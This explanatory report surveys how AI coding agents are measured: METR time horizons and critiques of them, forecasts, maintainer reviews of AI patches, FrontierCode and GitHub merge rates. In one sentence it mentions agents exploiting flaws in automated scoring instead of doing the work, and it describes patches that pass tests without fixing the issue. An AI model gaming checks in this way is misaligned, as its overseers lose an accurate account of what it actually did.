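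Failed runs also more often produced patches smaller than the original. The agents may have missed some of the places that needed changing, but a smaller patch can also be a neater solution. Because the study pooled five benchmarks with different projects and instructions, the pattern doesn't prove that spreading a change over more files causes failure.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) used a much larger collection of 45,769 tasks, mostly in Python. One model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times on average. It solved half of the tasks every time, a third of them never, and only 18% with mixed results, so success depended mostly on the task rather than on luck.

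The researchers trained a program to predict from 54 properties of a task whether the agent would solve it at least once. In 86% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved task, the program gave the solved task the higher chance of success. The most useful properties for prediction were the number of lines the original patch deletes, the number of separate blocks it edits and the distance between those blocks. So the agent failed more often on tasks whose original patch made scattered edits, even within a single file.

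The size and layout of the repository alone gave 84% accuracy, almost as high as the patch did. This figure may be too high, because tasks from the same repository could appear in both the training and test data, so the program could learn which projects were hard. The wording of the issue gave only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, though it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty.

Both studies measure difficulty from the original patch, which doesn't exist yet when a new request comes in. The hire shop's owner could ask for half-day rentals in one sentence without knowing whether that meant changing two files or twenty.

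### Private company code

Public benchmarks mostly use open-source projects, whose code and conventions a model may know from training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a September 2026 test on code that the vendor licensed from companies. The test ran eight systems on ten tasks, eight times each, with the harness that companies would normally use for each model.

| Model | Tasks solved, on average |
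|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing system has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the system set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service for each customer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent has to put the right amounts on each invoice, report a rejected address without stopping the invoice, and send completed sales back to the tax service. The instructions describe this behaviour, but the agent has to find where in the code it belongs.

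GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE in May, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 16.2% of these tasks. Differences in models and harnesses probably do not fully explain a gap this large. The gap suggests that skill at making long changes to open-source projects carries over only partly to work that depends on a company's own rules and services.

The exact scores are much less certain. With only ten tasks, each accounts for ten percentage points, and running a task eight times doesn't make the selection more representative. Specific Labs also chose the tasks itself, looking for demanding work with business consequences, so typical changes at the same companies might well be easier.

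## How long a software task AI can complete

METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which puts very different kinds of software work on one scale. Counting the files or lines in a patch works less well, since a one-line fix can take a day to find. The tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate have grown from about 30 seconds of human work in 2022 to about a working week in late 2026. The longest estimates are the least certain, and models do worse on the few METR tasks that depend on judgement.

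### Timing people and fitting a curve

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR estimates time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone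 took while checking the task for faults.

METR then runs an agent six times on every task, and a program scores each attempt. Staff review runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

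$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

The method requires tasks of very different lengths. No existing benchmark included both tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and tasks hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The first has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, supplies most of the tasks that take minutes or hours. The third, RE-Bench, has AI research problems on which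 most experts can make progress in eight hours.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also those of newcomers to the code, because METR's testers are in the position of a contractor at the hire shop who has never seen it before. That contractor might need twenty minutes to find the missing day in `rental_days`, while the programmer who wrote it might need two. A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

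### Working out a model's chances

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds 50% of the time on software tasks that take human experts about 12 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them about 70 minutes. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve relating success rate to task length.

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the 80% task is 720/70, or about 10.3 times, shorter. Making a task 10.3 times shorter therefore makes the odds four times better:

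$$10.3^{\,b}=4,\qquad b=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10.3}\approx 0.59$$

The odds of success are even on a 12-hour task. A five-minute fix is 144 times shorter, so its odds are $144^{0.59}$, or about 19 to 1, which is a 95% chance. A 40-hour task is 3.3 times longer, so its odds are about 0.49 to 1, a 33% chance.

These predictions roughly match the results on SWE-bench Verified, a quite different collection of tasks. The curve gives Opus 4.6 a 91% chance of completing a 15-minute task. On bugs that reviewers estimated would take under 15 minutes to fix, the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved 93%. For a two-hour task, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a 74% chance. On bugs estimated to take one to four hours, Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Opus 4.8 solved 74%.

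A simpler theory would be that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve with every additional $h$ of task length:

$$p(t)=0.5^{\,t/h}$$

Under this theory, the 80% horizon is always $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but the real figure is 70 minutes. The two curves give quite different predictions:

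| Length of task | METR's type of curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

Like Opus 4.6, GPT-5 had a much shorter 80% horizon than 50% horizon. When it came out, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

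The most likely reason for the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is that tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Mixing such tasks would produce a wide gap even if the failure rate were constant within each task. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 200 hours on half of all tasks and two hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 10 hours, but its overall 80% horizon is about an hour and a half, because its success rate on the second group falls quickly as tasks get longer.

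Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, which would make them do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. The two horizons alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. But GPT-5's results suggest that someone deciding what to give an agent should consider the kind of task as well as its length.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph doesn't address reliability. The objection has some force, since extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds. Assuming a constant failure rate instead gives about 10 minutes, and both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar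 pace to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has.

### The trend up to early 2026

The GPT-3.5 estimate in this table comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Most of the others come from the revised set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – |
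| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months on average.

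METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later models improved faster than that, but the estimated pace also depends on the tasks. The January 2026 revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
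| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on which doubling time they use. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3 if it doubles every seven months, 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from re-measuring old models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap widely, at 129–211 days with the original tasks and 107–161 with the revised ones.

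METR was running out of long tasks to test the strongest models. Locating a model's horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The human times for long tasks were also poorly supported, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

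As a result, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. Even at one doubling every 131 days, the length of task AI can complete would take about 16 months to grow that much. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee points out that the apparent jump in early 2026 could therefore be partly a statistical artefact.

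On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This limit affected the 50% horizon first, and Marcus observes that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% success.

### Longer tasks and judgement in the November 2026 update

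METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete has continued to double about every 3.6 months.

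The new tasks let METR test models beyond 16 hours, but its results still depend on how long people would take, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, the true horizon would be closer to half a week. The continued growth is better supported than the exact horizon, because an error that affected all the tasks equally would not change the doubling time.

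The open-ended tasks come from AI research and depend on judgement. In one, a model designs a new test of AI systems that METR could use, and METR staff score the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

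The designs are getting better, though. METR rated designs by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas those by models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it in practice.

Training may explain much of the difference between these tasks and coding. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to judge. A program can check whether the hire shop's new booking system passes its tests, but the shop might wait years to find out whether replacing the old one was a good decision. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

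METR has too few judgement tasks to plot a trend for them, and its researcher Matt Putz expects that to remain difficult. These two tasks are not ordinary programming, so they are only indirect evidence about software design or code review, where a person also has to judge quality without a complete test. But they are a reason not to assume that a one-week horizon on checkable tasks means a one-week horizon on such work.

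### Unrealistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, the best-known critique of the graph, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on differences between the tasks and real work that METR had already listed. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to save a limited resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. Its environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

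A real job at the hire shop could differ in all these ways. While an agent moves customer records to a new database, staff keep taking bookings in the old one. If the agent deletes the wrong table, the shop may lose a day's business. And if the accountant and the owner want different things from the new system, someone has to get them to agree.

METR also rated its tasks on 16 such factors, called "messiness" factors. In its original results, which covered models up to early 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the low score alone doesn't show how much messiness matters, since those models also failed many long, tidy tasks.

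METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. That supports using the graph to track progress on one type of work, but counts against reading a horizon as the length of any job a model can do. Work inside AI companies gives the same impression. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

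Planned Obsolescence suggests, however, that in early 2026 agents already had time horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks.

Witkin also raises the possibility of contamination, meaning that models may have memorised some answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. METR keeps other tasks private and tests open models only through hosting companies that don't retain the data, but this doesn't prevent models from memorising the public tasks. Memorisation could have raised the horizons, and it could have exaggerated their growth if newer models have memorised more than older ones.

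### Few human testers

Witkin considers the human times a more serious problem. HCAST's developers recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR employees. METR's original analysis used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general.

Pay is another concern, because testers earned $50–$100 an hour and so received more basic pay if they worked slowly. They could also earn two bonuses. The bonus for succeeding was half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all testers spent on the task, and the bonus for being the fastest to succeed was the full rate multiplied by the same average. For a tester on $100 an hour, spending an extra hour on a task that took two hours on average meant another $100 in basic pay, but could mean losing a $200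 bonus for being fastest. The scheme therefore rewarded speed for testers with a good chance of coming first, but gave the others less reason to hurry.

How much this matters depends on whether the errors are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If every recorded time were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would be too. The doubling time would stay the same, because the line on a logarithmic graph would shift without changing slope. But if only the times for long tasks were too long, newer models would appear to have improved more than they had.

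ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by recalculating the results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
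| Assume a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times higher or lower |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher |

Counting people's failures raises the horizons because a task that many people fail is harder than it looks from the times of those who succeed. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens claims about the exact length of task a model can complete more than it weakens the claim that horizons are growing quickly.

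ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the graph would understate how fast the horizons have grown.

Comparisons with people depend much more on how motivated the testers are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a measure of the task length at which a model and METR's testers are equally likely to succeed. On METR's existing data, Claude had basically caught up with the testers. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, that length would be only 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Under that assumption, the estimated date at which AI would reach human level moved only from early to late 2026.

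### Forecasts based on the trend

Several people have used METR's figures to make forecasts that can be checked. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. In August, GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes led one commenter on *tdko's Shortform* to doubt this, since it would have required an eightfold increase within months. The commenter was right, as even Opus 4.6 reached only 70 minutes in February 2026. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was off by only months.

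The same scenario looks less accurate for late 2026. According to Naam, its curve projected that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, whereas METR's new estimate is about a week, even at the easier standard of 50% success.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at another possibility. Before the summer of 2025, there had seemed to be reasonably good arguments that larger training runs and more reinforcement learning could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over two. Progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jumps that an eight-hour horizon would have required. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, at least on METR's central estimate.

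Forecasters made these two errors by expecting too much, but Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected too little. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year pointed to somewhat less than 20. Cotra went a little higher because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. She gave a 60% chance to a result between 15 and 40 hours, a 20% chance to a lower one and a 20% chance to a higher one.

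Soon afterwards, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double that of a model two and a half months older. Cotra didn't take the exact number literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. In Planned Obsolescence, she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

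| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | Reached in early 2026 |
| Possibility described by ryan_greenblatt | 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | About 2 hours in August, passed 8 in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| Cotra, revised | More than 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |

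If a working week is 40 hours, the November estimate is well above Cotra's first forecast and at the top of her 60% range. Her revised forecast currently looks too high. Naam describes an independent extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that also suggests a figure well under 100 hours. Todd used an index of model ability that Anthropic maintains to estimate that the most powerful models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

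The comparison is inexact because Cotra's revised guess was about tasks like those in METR's older set, and the new set contains longer and more open-ended work. On the older type of task, the best models may be able to do more than a week's work. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months, and only a few weeks of 2026 remain.

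## Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

Most of the scores so far count a patch as a success if it passes a set of tests, but a project's maintainers decide what goes into its code. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review AI patches for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of mostly single-file fixes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after a correction for inconsistent reviewing. The newest model in that study dates from September 2025. Studies of real pull requests often report much higher acceptance rates, partly because many developers merge their own pull requests.

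### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The automated checks that projects usually run on every pull request wouldn't work on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated test. The agents' instructions hadn't asked for proper tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than usual.

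Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The main analysis counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that such mistakes are more common on its hardest tasks. If so, the real gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is somewhat smaller than METR estimates.

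### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree on which patches are good enough to merge. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human patches in the review, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest must have been close to acceptable, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

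METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68}=50\%$$

Test scores need no such correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after the correction. So the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

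METR's error bars don't account for the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 patches, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The corrected gap, estimated at 24.2 points, would then be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points.

### How acceptance changed over time

The maintainers' acceptance rate was below the test score in all three projects, by 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Even when METR used a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were roughly half those from the tests.

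Acceptance also seems to have improved more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This finding is much weaker, because it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it depends on which models are compared. When only the models that led the field at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

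METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks fall into two broad time bands. The horizons also aren't comparable with those from METR's own tasks. But they show how much a stricter standard can reduce the length of the tasks a model is judged able to handle.

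The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argues that even a tenfold gap would close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would close in about 8 to 17 months. His argument assumes that the horizon based on maintainers' judgments doubles as quickly as the one based on tests, and the study's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

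### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The most serious was that the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs of its own. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

Many patches fell into the first category despite passing the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which adds stronger tests to the same benchmark, helps explain how. It examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% had logic errors, and another 35% handled the main case but missed unusual ones. The new tests are also imperfect, since in 53 of the 500 tasks they require details specific to the original fix.

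The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The benchmark score hardly reflected this, because Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 tasks and Opus 4 on 60. GPT-5 passed on 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

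### Larger changes, reviewed by hand

The human patches in that study change about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers changes that average more than 500 lines. Its 18 issues come from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers took an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then examined one attempt for each of 15 issues, and judged that none was ready to merge. They found these problems:

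| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function worked, but it was wordier than the human version, repeated unnecessary type checks and did its own counting, although the library already had a function for that. The tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this.

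Apart from core functionality, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence that writing working code and finishing a pull request are separate skills. Even so, they needed only an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a developer took to do the whole job.

METR staff made these judgements without the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, so the same patches might have been good enough for other projects.

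### First attempts by older models

In both studies the agent had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and the human patches in the 2026 study had already been revised this way. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which projects merged most pull requests made with Claude Code, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them.

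The missing automated checks could have affected the results in either direction. Maintainers may have overlooked bugs that the checks would have caught, or rejected patches because they couldn't run the checks for reassurance.

For models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Some checks are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or run the agent's own tests on the old code to confirm that they fail. A language model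 judges style against the maintainer's written standard.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning a program prints through a new function, and the maintainer would not accept a fix that failed to do this. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output looks the same today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go there.

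Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% the same month. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and compared models on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
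| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

A patch that fails a blocker scores nothing, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts at the new tasks, a strong result for long changes with brief instructions. Its gap with Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on the easier version to 28 on the new tasks, so the easier version didn't show how much the models differ in handling bigger tasks and stricter criteria.

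These scores aren't directly comparable to the best model's 97% on SWE-bench Verified, because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder. Its standard may even be higher than the one human contributors face. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the originals.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Real pull requests avoid the artificial set-up of these studies. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests opened by five coding agents, mostly in 2025. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Codex opened almost two-thirds of the pull requests, so the average mostly reflects its rate.

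Acceptance also varied with the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) used the same collection and found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their changes meant to make a program faster. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and another that found the same for Claude Code when comparing pull requests by the same authors in the same projects.

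A merge shows that a maintainer approved the work only if somebody reviewed it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Review may have become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) estimates that the share without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. But that study identifies agents by the accounts that open the pull requests, so it misses the AI-written code that many people submit under their own names.

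Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied developers who used Claude Code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from mid-2026, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Pull requests were usually merged less than half an hour after they were opened.

Merge rates like these are weak evidence of which model is better. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five other model upgrades made no clear difference either. But just before those upgrades, the developers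 who switched were already merging about 95% of their pull requests within a week, so even a much better model could have raised the rate only slightly.

Acceptance also depends on the project. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which AI agents tried to make programs faster. Projects merged 57% of those they had decided on and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The merge rate was 33% in projects that had seldom merged agents' other pull requests and 84% in those that usually had.

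The researchers then reran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that its tests didn't cover. So acceptance decisions err in both directions. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human patches their projects had once merged, and these projects merged some changes that didn't make the program faster.

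Large projects, which get many contributions from strangers, have more trouble with AI-written code than the high merge rates suggest. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 people, reported in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. These figures are based on respondents' impressions rather than counts.

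The quality of what outside contributors send can also change quickly. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 these had stopped, and curl was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all written with AI help.

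## Testing, refactoring and other work besides bug fixing

Besides fixing reported bugs, developers explain how code behaves, write tests, reorganise old code and look for faults that nobody has noticed. In 2026, models that could fix nearly every bug in SWE-bench Verified completed about half of the tasks or fewer on benchmarks of other work. Harder tasks and stricter scoring explain much of that gap. Experiments that change a model's training test more directly whether skills carry over. In most of them, training a model on one kind of work also improved its performance on other kinds, but by much less.

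### Why a lower score may not mean poor transfer

Suppose an agent fixes 90% of the hire shop's reported bugs but completes only 45% of its refactoring jobs. The gap could mean that skill at bug fixing carries over badly to refactoring, or it could mean that the refactoring jobs are bigger, in which case the agent might do just as badly on bugs of the same size.

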